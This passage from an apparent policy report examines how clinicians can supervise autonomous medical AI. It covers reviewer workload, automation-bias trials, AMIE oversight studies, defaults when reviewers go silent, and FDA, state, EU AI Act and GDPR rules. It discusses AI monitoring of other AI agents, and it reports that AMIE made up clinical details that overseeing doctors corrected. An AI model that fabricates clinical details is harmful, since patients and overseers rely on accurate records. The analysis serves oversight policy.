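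These replies are persuasive where an excluded patient can see a clinician reasonably soon, but much weaker in a town with no eye doctor, where a patient whose photographs the software rejected may get no examination.

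## Clinician availability: whether a person can review in time

A rule that sends doubtful eye photographs to a specialist does little for patients in a town that has no specialist. Passing hard cases to a person helps only if someone reviews them in time and handles them better than the software would have. Hospitals often check only that a clinician is on the rota, which is the easiest part to arrange and the least informative about whether cases will be reviewed promptly and well.

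### What "available" means

Suppose a man who takes insulin at home reports a blood sugar of 62 mg/dL at two in the morning, and his app passes the case to the clinic's on-call service. The doctor on duty is busy with someone else and calls back 50 minutes later, when he is already too confused to answer properly. She is a surgeon covering for a colleague and last adjusted a long-acting insulin eight years ago. She has 30 other messages waiting, so she reads only his latest number and misses the three falling readings before it.

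For deciding what an AI may do, a clinician is available only if she is on duty, can respond before harm occurs, has the skill to judge the particular action, and has enough time per case to find an error. A clinic could truthfully report that a clinician was available all night even if she did not meet all of these conditions.

How quickly a clinician must respond depends on the action. Three days is fine for a lisinopril renewal if the patient has a week of tablets left, but 15 minutes may be too long for low blood sugar. Clinics should look at their slowest responses as well as their typical ones. If a service answers 95% of urgent messages within ten minutes, one in 20 still takes longer, and those delays probably cluster on nights when several patients fall ill at once.

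The skill a reviewer needs also depends on the action. Any GP can check a lisinopril renewal, but few could tell whether software has read a bowel biopsy correctly. If the only person available lacks the necessary skill, asking for her approval delays the action without making it safer.

### Minutes per case

A reviewer who approves 480 AI-drafted actions in an eight-hour shift has one minute for each. At 1,200 actions, she has 24 seconds for each, even if she takes no lunch break or phone calls. In the table, 1% of the drafts are wrong, and a proper check takes three minutes because the reviewer has to open the record and compare the order with the latest results.

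| | 480 cases | 1,200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Time available per case | 60 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Wrong drafts in the queue | About 5 | 12 |
| Time needed for proper checks | 24 hours | 60 hours |
| Reviewers needed | 3 | 7 or 8 |

If a shift has $T$ minutes and a proper check takes $m$ minutes, one clinician can review at most $T/m$ cases, here 160. With 1,200 prescriptions in the queue, she can check 160 and approve the other 1,040 unchecked, or look briefly at all of them. Either way, many prescriptions don't get the proper check a patient would expect on hearing that a doctor approves every one.

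A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones among the AI outputs they check, as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers catch only 30% of the planted errors, their review is stopping far fewer mistakes than the hospital assumed when it set its policy.

### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

A reviewer with plenty of time may still approve a mistake because the software has already suggested an answer. This tendency to accept automated output uncritically, called automation bias, matters most for systems whose main safeguard is a clinician's signature.

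*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that measured this bias directly. The physicians were all trained in AI and could choose whether to consult a language model. The model's recommendations included some errors for one group but none for the other. *Trust or Verify?*, a registry entry that appears to describe the same trial, names the model as ChatGPT-4o and gives planned dates of May to July 2025.

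According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians in a trial who received error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy. Those who received flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower overall and 18.3 points lower on the single most likely diagnosis. The newsletter attributes the drop to "AI exposure", which is misleading because both groups had access to AI. The trial measured the harm from flawed advice, and it doesn't show that these physicians would have done better without AI.

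A second randomised trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), found much less harm. In this crossover trial, pathologists read cases both with and without AI. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists adopted the wrong answer and did worse as a result in 12 of them, which is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those where the AI was wrong. The 10% is the figure to use when judging reviewers, because it covers only the cases where there was an AI error to catch. It may still slightly understate how often AI errors mislead pathologists who would otherwise have been right, since the 120 probably include cases they would have got wrong anyway.

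The pathologists could look at the tissue themselves, which may explain some of the difference. A clinician who sees only the AI's summary has less to check it against. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found that citations, which might seem to help, can make matters worse. In their study, 46 physicians, mostly experienced dermatologists, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers.

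Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the AI clearly helped overall. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and the AI offered a wrong one. The physicians' response depended heavily on the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| No citation supported the AI's wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one citation supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

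The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have judged its sources generously. Still, the physicians formed their own views before seeing the AI's, and most of them abandoned a correct answer when a source seemed to support the wrong one. This undermines the popular idea that a clinician is safe if she forms her own view first.

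Adding a clinician may not improve on the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors using AI diagnosed better than doctors using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. This is a good reason to test whether a particular review step catches errors. It is a rather weak reason to abolish review, because a doctor in a clinic may know things that are missing from a written case, such as that the patient never takes her evening tablets.

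### Four ways to supervise

Hospitals can place the clinician at different points in the work, and each arrangement uses her time differently.

| Design | What the clinician does | What determines her workload | Errors most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Agrees to each action | The number of actions | Those she doesn't notice |
| Review after the fact | Checks some or all completed actions | The share she checks | Those that do harm before she looks |
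| Alarm-only supervision | Responds when a reading or action crosses a limit | The number of alarms | Those that trigger no alarm |
| No supervision | Nothing on individual cases | None | Any that the software's own checks miss |

Review after the fact suits actions that someone can still undo the next morning, such as a routine booking. It also lets a clinic spread the reviewing over the week. It can replace advance approval after an initial period, as in Utah's prescribing pilots.

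Alarm-only supervision can catch more errors than approval of every case when the queue is long. Suppose an alarm flags 60 of the 1,200 cases, including nine of the 12 wrong ones. The reviewer then has eight minutes for each flagged case instead of 24 seconds, and she might well catch all nine errors. If she had glanced at all 1,200 cases, she might have caught four. However, no person will see the other three errors. An alarm set to catch those as well might flag 400 cases, which would leave the reviewer about a minute for each.

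In a workshop report on autonomous care, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) describes four levels of AI care for high blood pressure. At the third level, the AI uses an approved algorithm to tell patients to change their dose, and clinicians intervene only if safety thresholds are crossed. At the fourth, which PHTI calls hypothetical, the AI starts and adjusts prescriptions without clinician oversight.

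PHTI also writes that evidence is building for the two upper levels, but the randomised trials it cites tested the two lower ones, where a clinician makes or approves each change. Those trials support the treatment algorithms but can't show what happens when the algorithms act without a clinician's approval.

### Google's AMIE under supervision

Google's research on AMIE, a conversational AI that takes medical histories and suggests diagnoses, gives an idea of what supervision costs in doctors' time. In Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every chat live over a shared screen and had to interrupt if any of these occurred:

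- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others
- significant distress caused by the conversation
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

None of the seven supervising doctors had to stop a chat. This is encouraging, although with 100 patients the true rate of necessary stops could still be around 3%. The study also excluded people who needed emergency care, were pregnant, or had a mental health complaint. The supervisor went over any errors with the patient after each chat, so the AI may still have made mistakes that didn't require a stop. This level of supervision was right for a first study with real patients, but it would make little sense in a permanent service because it takes one doctor to watch the AI and another to see the patient.

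*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a less demanding arrangement called asynchronous oversight. A restricted version of AMIE takes the history but must not give the patient a diagnosis or personal treatment advice. A second AI agent checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it. AMIE then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A doctor later reads and edits them, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis until the doctor has approved it.

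The study used 60 scenarios played by actors. Each actor had the same consultation by text three times: with AMIE, with a primary care doctor early in their career, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three worked under the same restrictions. Twenty doctors with more experience oversaw the work without knowing who had taken the history, and 19 others rated the results.

| | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
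|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided giving individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseeing doctor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

Overseeing the AI took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a doctor could oversee five patients in the time she now needs for three. That would help a busy clinic, but it wouldn't make up for the shortage in a region with a tenth of the doctors it needs. The saving is uncertain because the two times come from separate studies.

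The high acceptance rate could mean that AMIE's drafts were good or that the overseers were lenient, and the study contains evidence of both. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than those of either group of clinicians. But the independent raters approved of the overseeing doctor's decision in only half of AMIE's cases, and often thought the doctor had not edited the notes appropriately. The edits improved the diagnosis in four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13.

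The overseeing doctors' review was still useful, because they reliably corrected details that AMIE had made up. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the raters and overseers had different ideas of what a note is for. The doctors also found the work tiring, partly because AMIE's notes were long. In a real clinic, with many notes to review by the end of the day, they would probably edit less carefully than they did in the study.

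Other services fall between live and delayed review. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat agent from the French company Alan. A GP must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over. That is quick enough for advice about a rash but may be too slow for chest pain, and Mo excludes high-risk conversations.

### When nobody answers

Every form of review before action needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer does not respond. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sets out such a rule for software that manages long-term conditions such as high blood pressure. The software uses reinforcement learning to learn which actions earn the most reward, and it is rewarded for bringing a patient's condition under control sooner. A supervisory layer sends each proposed action down one of three routes.

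| Route | Example | What silence does |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous execution | Booking a follow-up visit or sending a refill reminder | Nothing, because nobody has to answer |
| Clinician review with default | A standard increase in blood pressure treatment | The action goes ahead when the time limit expires |
| Clinician decision required | Starting a new drug, or treating an unusual patient | The action waits |

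An action must meet several conditions to take the first route. It must be operational rather than clinical and carry little risk, the software must be confident, and the patient must resemble the patients in its training data. The contact must also respect the patient's consent and limits on how often the service may call. The danger is that an action classed as operational can still affect a patient's care. For example, booking an ultrasound for a swollen leg would count as scheduling, so a wrong date could pass through this route without anyone seeing it.

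Under the second route, a dose change goes ahead unless the doctor objects. This is a delegated action (A3), because her silence might mean that she agreed, that she was on holiday, or that the message went to an address nobody reads. The route is the most tempting because it lets a clinic say that a doctor reviews every change without making patients wait for her. But it protects patients least when they need it most, since more changes go ahead unread on a day when half the staff are ill.

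Clinicians may often fail to respond to recommendations. Independent actuarial modelling by Havarti Risk, cited by Singh and colleagues, assumes that 25% of recommendations lead to action when an insurer runs the programme and 50% when it is part of the provider's own care. Many recommendations fail for other reasons, such as a patient who can't travel, but a clinic with similar figures shouldn't expect a prompt reply to every message. It should count how many actions take effect because the time limit expired. If most do, the clinic is running an unsupervised service and should judge the evidence for the software by the standard for unsupervised use.

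On the third route, waiting for a reply can harm the patient. A woman whose blood pressure stays at 180 while a request sits in a queue isn't given the wrong drug, but her risk of a stroke remains high. This harm is easy to overlook because the log records no action and therefore no error. Singh and colleagues would give a case higher priority if the patient has gone too long without improving, which is sensible as long as someone is available to see the priority.

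The paper's simulation tested how the software learns to choose treatments for invented patients. It did not include clinicians responding to the three routes, so how often each default would do harm is unknown.

What the software should do by default when no clinician answers depends on whether waiting or a wrong action would do more harm, and this can vary within a single task. The software might lower an insulin dose after an hour without an answer, but wait for one before raising the dose. Some defaults avoid the choice between waiting and acting. If nobody answers a request to renew lisinopril for three months, the software could supply one week and ask again. It could also pass the request to a second clinician, or stop accepting new patients when the queue holds more requests than the staff can read.

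### Devices that act because no clinician can arrive

Medicine already lets machines treat people when waiting for a clinician would be fatal or impractical. Public defibrillators and closed-loop insulin pumps are the best-known examples, and supporters of autonomous AI could fairly cite them as precedents. But the absence of a clinician was only one reason for allowing these devices to act.

A defibrillator in a railway station is for people whose heart has stopped pumping blood. Brain damage begins within minutes, often before an ambulance can arrive. The device reads the heart's rhythm through two pads and allows a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock might correct. In most models a bystander presses the button, but she doesn't have to interpret the rhythm. She only has to see that the person is unresponsive and not breathing normally. Developers can test the device beforehand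 on recorded heart rhythms with known answers. A shock is the only treatment it can give, and it does not give one to someone who has merely fainted.

A closed-loop insulin pump adjusts insulin every few minutes based on glucose sensor readings, including while the wearer sleeps. No clinic could approve hundreds of changes a day for each patient. The FDA approved the first such pump in 2016. The pump gives fast-acting insulin in small amounts, so it can give less when readings fall, but it can't remove insulin already given. If the sensor fails, the pump can return to a preset rate. A clinician chooses the settings, and the wearer or a parent learns how to respond to alarms and keeps something sweet nearby.

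Both devices measure the variable that determines the treatment, choose among very few actions, and do something reasonably safe when the measurement fails. A conversational agent that starts a heart drug in a county without a cardiologist would face the same shortage of clinicians, but it would have to rely on the patient's description of her breathlessness and would have no preset rate to fall back on. It would need other safeguards, such as a recent blood test, a low starting dose, and a call from a nurse two days later.

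### Is unsupervised care better than none?

The argument from scarcity is that patients who can't see a clinician should not have to wait until AI is as good as one. PHTI's report makes this argument about high blood pressure, which affects nearly half of American adults, or about 120 million people. Only one in four of them has it under control, although the drugs are effective and mostly cheap. Participants in the November 2025 workshop behind the report felt strongly that AI should be compared with the care people actually get in a given place, which for many patients is poor or nonexistent.

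Say an AI would bring blood pressure under control for 300 of 1,000 untreated people and cause two serious side effects, while a good doctor would cause only one. Refusing the AI for that reason would leave those 300 people at higher risk of strokes. Delay and neglect harm patients too, even if nobody files an incident report.

ARPA-H, a US agency, applies the same reasoning to heart failure and heart attacks, pointing out that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. In January 2026 it launched ADVOCATE, a programme to develop an agent that, among other things, writes and modifies prescriptions and recommends when a human should step in. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* describes the programme's scope as tasks a cardiologist could do over the phone. The programme will run for four years with a budget of $62.7 million, of which ARPA-H has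 committed as much as $33.7 million for year one.

Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc, will build agents for patients with heart failure and must submit a package for FDA authorisation within 24 months of the award. Duke University will test the agents in five health systems and at rural sites, and Kaiser Permanente plans randomised trials. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently.

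ADVOCATE also tries to reduce the need for human reviewers. Stanford is building a second AI that monitors the agents in three stages. It picks out unusual cases, screens them against rules, and sends some to a slower auditing agent that explains its findings. Unlike a doctor, an AI overseer can read every case without getting tired. But if it learned from data similar to the agents', it may miss the same problems they do, and somebody must still act on what it finds. When an agent correctly spots worsening heart failure in a remote county, a clinician must be available to respond, even if from 200 miles away.

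Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, argue the opposing case with examples from sub-Saharan Africa. Clinics in Tanzania use software called CAD4TB to look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and it is mainly attractive because it works where nobody is trained to read them. Brown and Yamoah argue that patients are not told that software has read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human reading. If the software misses active tuberculosis, the patient may go home untreated and infect their family. Brown and Yamoah describe similar gaps in eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia, and in Ghanaian phone services where a chatbot may determine whether a person seeks care.

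Brown and Yamoah propose that patients should know when an AI is making the decision, receive an explanation they can understand, and be able to have a human review the decision before it takes effect. Their paper is conceptual and includes no interviews with patients. Part of their argument about Zambia relies on published studies not mentioning what patients knew, but some clinics may have told them. They acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region understand these systems, and that researchers still need to test whether human review is feasible in poorly staffed clinics.

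The two sides disagree more about what a shortage of clinicians justifies than about whether AI can help. According to PHTI's report, less-resourced health systems may accept weaker evidence when the alternatives are demonstrably worse. If this happened across a country, doctors would check the AI used for wealthy patients, but nobody would check the AI used for poor patients. Each local decision might be reasonable, yet the software could become the reason nobody hires the missing doctors. The workshop's participant list includes people from health systems, insurers, developers, universities, investment firms and government, but no patients, although they would bear the consequences of relying on weaker evidence.

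Comparing unsupervised AI with no care also leaves out AI supervised by a clinician elsewhere. Asynchronous oversight doesn't require the clinician to be in the same town as the patient or awake at the same hour. A health service that proposes to remove the clinician should first show that it can't get one to review cases by phone or overnight.

Even giving patients the right to a human reading may take less of a radiologist's time than it appears. If a Tanzanian clinic screened 1,000 people and 50 asked for a radiologist's opinion, a radiologist in Dar es Salaam who took three minutes per film would need two and a half hours. CAD4TB can run at clinics without an internet connection, though, and films from those clinics might have to travel on a memory card with the next supply delivery. Those patients would wait several days for the reading, and someone would first have to tell them that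 they could ask for it.

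## Law and institutional rules: who may allow an AI to act

A clinic with no doctor on site may have a strong medical case for letting software renew lisinopril prescriptions but no right to use it. Several bodies can refuse permission, and each reviews a different part of the arrangement.

| Who can refuse | What it decides | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Device regulator | Whether the company may market the software for this use | The company can't lawfully sell it |
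| Licensing authority | Who may practise medicine and prescribe | The pharmacy has no valid prescription to fill |
| Data-protection authority | Whether software may use the patient's data and decide about her alone | The clinic must stop, or have a person decide |
| Payer | Whether it pays for work that no clinician did | The clinic may act but bears the cost |
| Liability insurer | Whether the clinic's policy covers the harm | The clinic may act but risks paying damages itself |
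| Hospital or clinic | Which functions to switch on, and for which patients | The software stays off |

A payer or an insurer can't make an AI's action unlawful, but a small clinic would probably treat an uninsured action as forbidden. Approval from one body doesn't bind the others. After UpDoc announced FDA clearance for its insulin app, the law firm McGuireWoods published an alert, *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), advising healthcare providers to check whether payers and regulators permit AI agents, and to review their malpractice cover and vendor contracts.

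The American Medical Association (AMA), which publishes the billing codes that US payers use, has proposed a framework for "clinically meaningful algorithmic analyses". Under it, a hospital could bill for software's interpretation of a scan, a panel of blood tests or a heart recording without a physician doing the analysis. According to National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*, a tool could qualify for a code and still need FDA clearance, and a cleared tool might not qualify for payment. Nursing organisations object that hospitals would earn money from an algorithm's work while bedside nurses still could not bill separately for theirs. The codes could also affect how much supervision a hospital provides, since it would save money by leaving the doctor out if a reading paid the same either way.

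### Which decision-support software escapes device regulation

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of software from that definition, including software for a facility's administrative tasks, such as billing and scheduling. An agent that only books visits therefore needs no clearance, but one that decides how soon a patient with a swollen leg needs a scan would be harder to classify as administrative.

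Software that advises clinicians is also outside the definition if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The document is guidance, so it is not binding. The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

| Criterion | Software meets it by | Software fails it by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | Using no medical images, laboratory instrument signals or continuous sensor patterns | Reading an X-ray or a stream of glucose readings |
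| 2. Information | Displaying or analysing ordinary medical information, such as a test result in the record or a clinical guideline | Relying on data with no accepted relevance to the patient's care |
| 3. Role | Supporting a health professional's decision with recommendations | Directing or replacing her judgement, or advising the patient instead |
| 4. Review | Letting her review the basis for the advice herself | Addressing a decision too urgent for that review |

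Failing any one of the four is enough to make the software a device.

The lisinopril software can meet all the criteria when it advises a doctor. It uses a blood-pressure reading from her last visit and a potassium result from the record, both of which FDA counts as medical information. It suggests a one-month renewal and shows the doctor the readings, the overdue test and the guideline it followed. If it analysed continuous sensor readings instead, it would fail the first criterion. FDA makes this distinction for glucose, treating a single laboratory result as medical information and a continuous monitor's readings as a pattern.

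Sending the same advice to the patient would make the software a device, because the statute excludes only recommendations to a health professional. The distinction makes sense because a doctor may notice that a suggested dose is absurd, while a patient usually has nothing to compare it with. Under other policies, FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk patient apps, but they are still devices.

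Urgency matters for a similar reason. FDA reasons that a clinician facing a time-critical decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from her weight, smoking and blood pressure can therefore be exempt from FDA oversight, but FDA oversees software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A tool may also suggest a care pathway for chronic back pain without being regulated, but FDA would regulate the same function for back pain after an accident.

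A system that automatically sends a prescription no longer supports a professional's decision, because no professional makes one for that patient. A vendor that adds a setting for automatic release could turn exempt software into an unauthorised device, even if the part that assesses the request stays the same. The exclusion readily covers A0 and A1, may cover a draft that a doctor reviews and finalises at A2, and is unlikely to cover A3.

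### How far the 2026 guidance loosened the rules

The most important change concerns software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. In its 2022 guidance, FDA treated such software as a device. It has since dropped that language, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out, but it still holds that a "specific" output or directive fails the third criterion. FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a tool may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics.

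Under the old rule, if a patient could safely take only one drug, the developer had to accept regulation of the tool as a device or pad its answer with worse options. The new rule depends on whether only one option is appropriate, and the developer will usually be the first to judge that.

Lawyers disagree about how much the revised guidance changes. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies remain. Covington's reading is more accurate for software that acts on its own, because the criteria that exclude patient-facing, image-reading and urgent functions all remain, and a single recommendation still has to go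 to a professional who can reject it.

The fourth criterion is weaker because it depends on what the software's maker intends and discloses. FDA recommends that the maker describe the intended patients, the inputs, how the algorithm works, and how well it performed, including in groups where its performance is untested or varies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data. Doctors could use this information to check the advice, but the criterion doesn't measure whether they do, so software can stay exempt indefinitely even if doctors accept its advice 98 times in 100. Even with the sources in front of them, the dermatologists gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

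Congress allowed FDA to bring a software function back under device rules if the agency finds, after notice and comment, that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Federal control of products, state control of practice

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a product for a stated use. States decide who may practise medicine, through licensing laws and boards that can discipline doctors or revoke their licences. This division worked well enough when the product and the practitioner were separate, as with a scalpel and a surgeon, but software that assesses a patient and issues a prescription is both product and practitioner.

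Prescribing is governed by both federal and state law. Federal law allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law to administer such drug", and state law determines who qualifies. So an FDA clearance can't make software a licensed practitioner. Utah's AI prescribing pilots depend on the state suspending some of its rules.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would change federal law to let an AI system count as a prescribing practitioner if the state concerned authorises it and FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. No system could prescribe under the bill until a state authorised it, although people on both sides sometimes describe the bill as letting AI prescribe. Representative David Schweikert introduced it in January 2025, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse,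 as a version in the previous Congress did, if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

Illinois has moved in the opposite direction for mental health. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, with the patient's written consent if the software records or transcribes sessions. But she may not let AI

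- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate therapeutically with clients
- detect their emotions or mental states
- produce treatment plans that she has not reviewed and approved

Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

The treatment-plan rule writes case-specific approval into law, while the ban on therapeutic conversation applies however closely the therapist supervises. The ban is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to establish that the software talked to clients. But it also rules out services that might help, such as a tool that practises breathing exercises with a patient between sessions under her therapist's plan, and it does little about people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot not marketed as therapy.

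McGuireWoods expects clinical AI to remain a support tool, partly because of state rules on the practice of medicine. That is a fair forecast for most states, but any legislature can change its own state's law. The same software may soon be allowed to renew prescriptions in one state, required to wait for a clinician's signature in another, and barred from talking to patients in a third.

### FDA's pilot and its questions about generative AI

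FDA has begun to let some unauthorised products into use while it gathers evidence on them through TEMPO, a pilot for digital devices for chronic conditions. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) names the first participant, a glucose program from the sensor maker Dexcom, chosen on 22 July 2026. By September, four companies had joined. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*, two of them, Cadence Solutions and Limbic, use generative AI, for which FDA has no formal guidance. The pilot is not specifically for generative AI, but it may provide some of FDA's early evidence on the technology.

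In FDA's TEMPO pilot, a participating company asks FDA not to enforce certain requirements, above all the need for authorisation before sale. The request can also cover the federal rules on informed consent and ethics review for research, as FDA explained in slides for applicants. In return, the company collects data from real use, shares it with FDA and later applies for marketing authorisation, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot*. FDA plans to accept about ten companies in each of four clinical areas.

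FDA limits the risk by restricting its forbearance to devices that do not have the potential for serious risk to patients and are used for care under ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that rewards measurable improvements in health. Dexcom's program, for example, provides monitoring and guidance and helps screen for diabetes, but its listed use does not include prescribing.

FDA also states that it has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for these uses. Patients should hear this in plain words, especially if the company does not have to obtain the consent that research normally requires. A patient who learns that her app is in an FDA pilot could easily conclude that FDA has found it effective.

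The pilot does not change state law. Limbic makes AI for mental health care, and if one of its products conducted therapy, FDA's decision not to enforce its own rules would not make that product lawful in Illinois.

For the longer term, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a scheme that grades functions on two axes. The first is how independently a function acts, ranging from providing information without directing anyone, to directing an action, to acting under supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second is the harm a wrong output could do, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which adds that patient-facing functions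 may need stronger controls. Examples of autonomous action include prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders.

This resembles researchers' proposals to pair autonomy levels with risk tiers, and it would be a real improvement on asking only whether software is a device. But the paper proposes no policy changes and does not address whether FDA has the legal authority to use the scheme. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That approach is reasonable for a health risk score, but if an action can't be undone, monitoring would detect a mistake only after it had affected the patient.

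### The European Union: device law, the AI Act and data protection

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Under its Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa. It is in class IIb if the decisions could lead to serious deterioration or surgery, and in class III, the highest, if they could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. A separate rule puts closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators in class III because the device's own diagnosis largely determines the treatment. An independent body must assess any product in class IIa or above before it is sold.

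Device law doesn't require a doctor to approve each output. ChestLink, for example, has its European certificate for signing off normal chest X-rays alone.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. These duties were due to apply to devices from 2 August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028. For systems that triage emergency patients, which the Act lists separately, the date is now 2 December 2027. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply directly, which could make the 2028 date less important. If lawmakers agreed, any duty of human oversight would have to come from device law.

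Article 14 contains that duty. The maker must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able to

- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for signs of failure
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

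Under Article 26, the hospital must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

### Whether oversight means approving each case

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each case. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context, which would make little sense if every system needed that approval. In the same article, the drafters wrote a stricter rule for AI that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, but not for medical AI. That rule generally forbids any action until two competent people have separately verified the match.

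Alarm-only supervision could therefore satisfy Article 14 if a trained person can see what the system is doing and stop it in time, but a service that nobody watches could not. Reviewing actions the next morning would probably be enough only if someone can still reverse them. For an irreversible action, a hospital would have to exercise control earlier, by requiring approval, fixing a dose limit or interrupting the system before it gives the dose. Courts have not yet settled what supervision is sufficient.

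Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people, including patients, a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a treatment would qualify, and telling a patient that her scan shows no cancer probably would too, but a reminder to book a blood test hardly would.

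The right has exceptions, but they are narrower for health data. A clinic generally needs suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that allows the decision for reasons of substantial public interest. A patient who consents can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. A delegated action can therefore be lawful without advance approval. But consent must be freely given, and a patient might fairly say that hers was not if she would otherwise have waited four months for a dermatologist.

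Having a doctor sign every decision does not necessarily exempt a hospital from Article 22. European regulators' guidelines accept human involvement only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when deciding about a loan. A court could reason the same way about a hospital whose doctors release 1,200 AI-drafted decisions in a shift. If so, the hospital would still need the patients' consent, despite the doctors' signatures.

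### Rules inside the hospital

A lawful product still needs a decision from the institution that uses it, and the AMA's non-binding framework for agentic AI, from October 2026, offers a structure for making one. As Kallur summarises it, clinical authority should be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". It asks four questions, which a clinic could answer like this for lisinopril:

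| The AMA's question | A clinic's answer |
|---|---|
| What clinical function does the AI perform? | It renews unchanged prescriptions for stable adults at this clinic |
| What shows that it can, and what happens if it fails? | Results from a silent trial here; a missed high potassium could disturb the heart's rhythm |
| What may it do, and under what conditions? | Send one month's supply if the blood test is recent; otherwise pass the request to a doctor |
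| Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes? | The vendor for reading the record correctly; the clinic for the criteria and for checking results |

The AMA wants providers to revisit the second and third answers often and to assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

The framework sets no error rate below which an AI may act alone. It allows the required oversight to be "human or institutional". A clinic's standing criteria, audits and limits are institutional oversight, so the framework seems to leave room for A3. That may conflict with the AMA's own resolution of June 2026, which Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026) quotes as requiring the association to lobby for rules under which AI tools are "used at the direction of the treating physician". The two are compatible if a physician's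 plan for a patient counts as direction, as it does with UpDoc, but not if the physician must direct each action.

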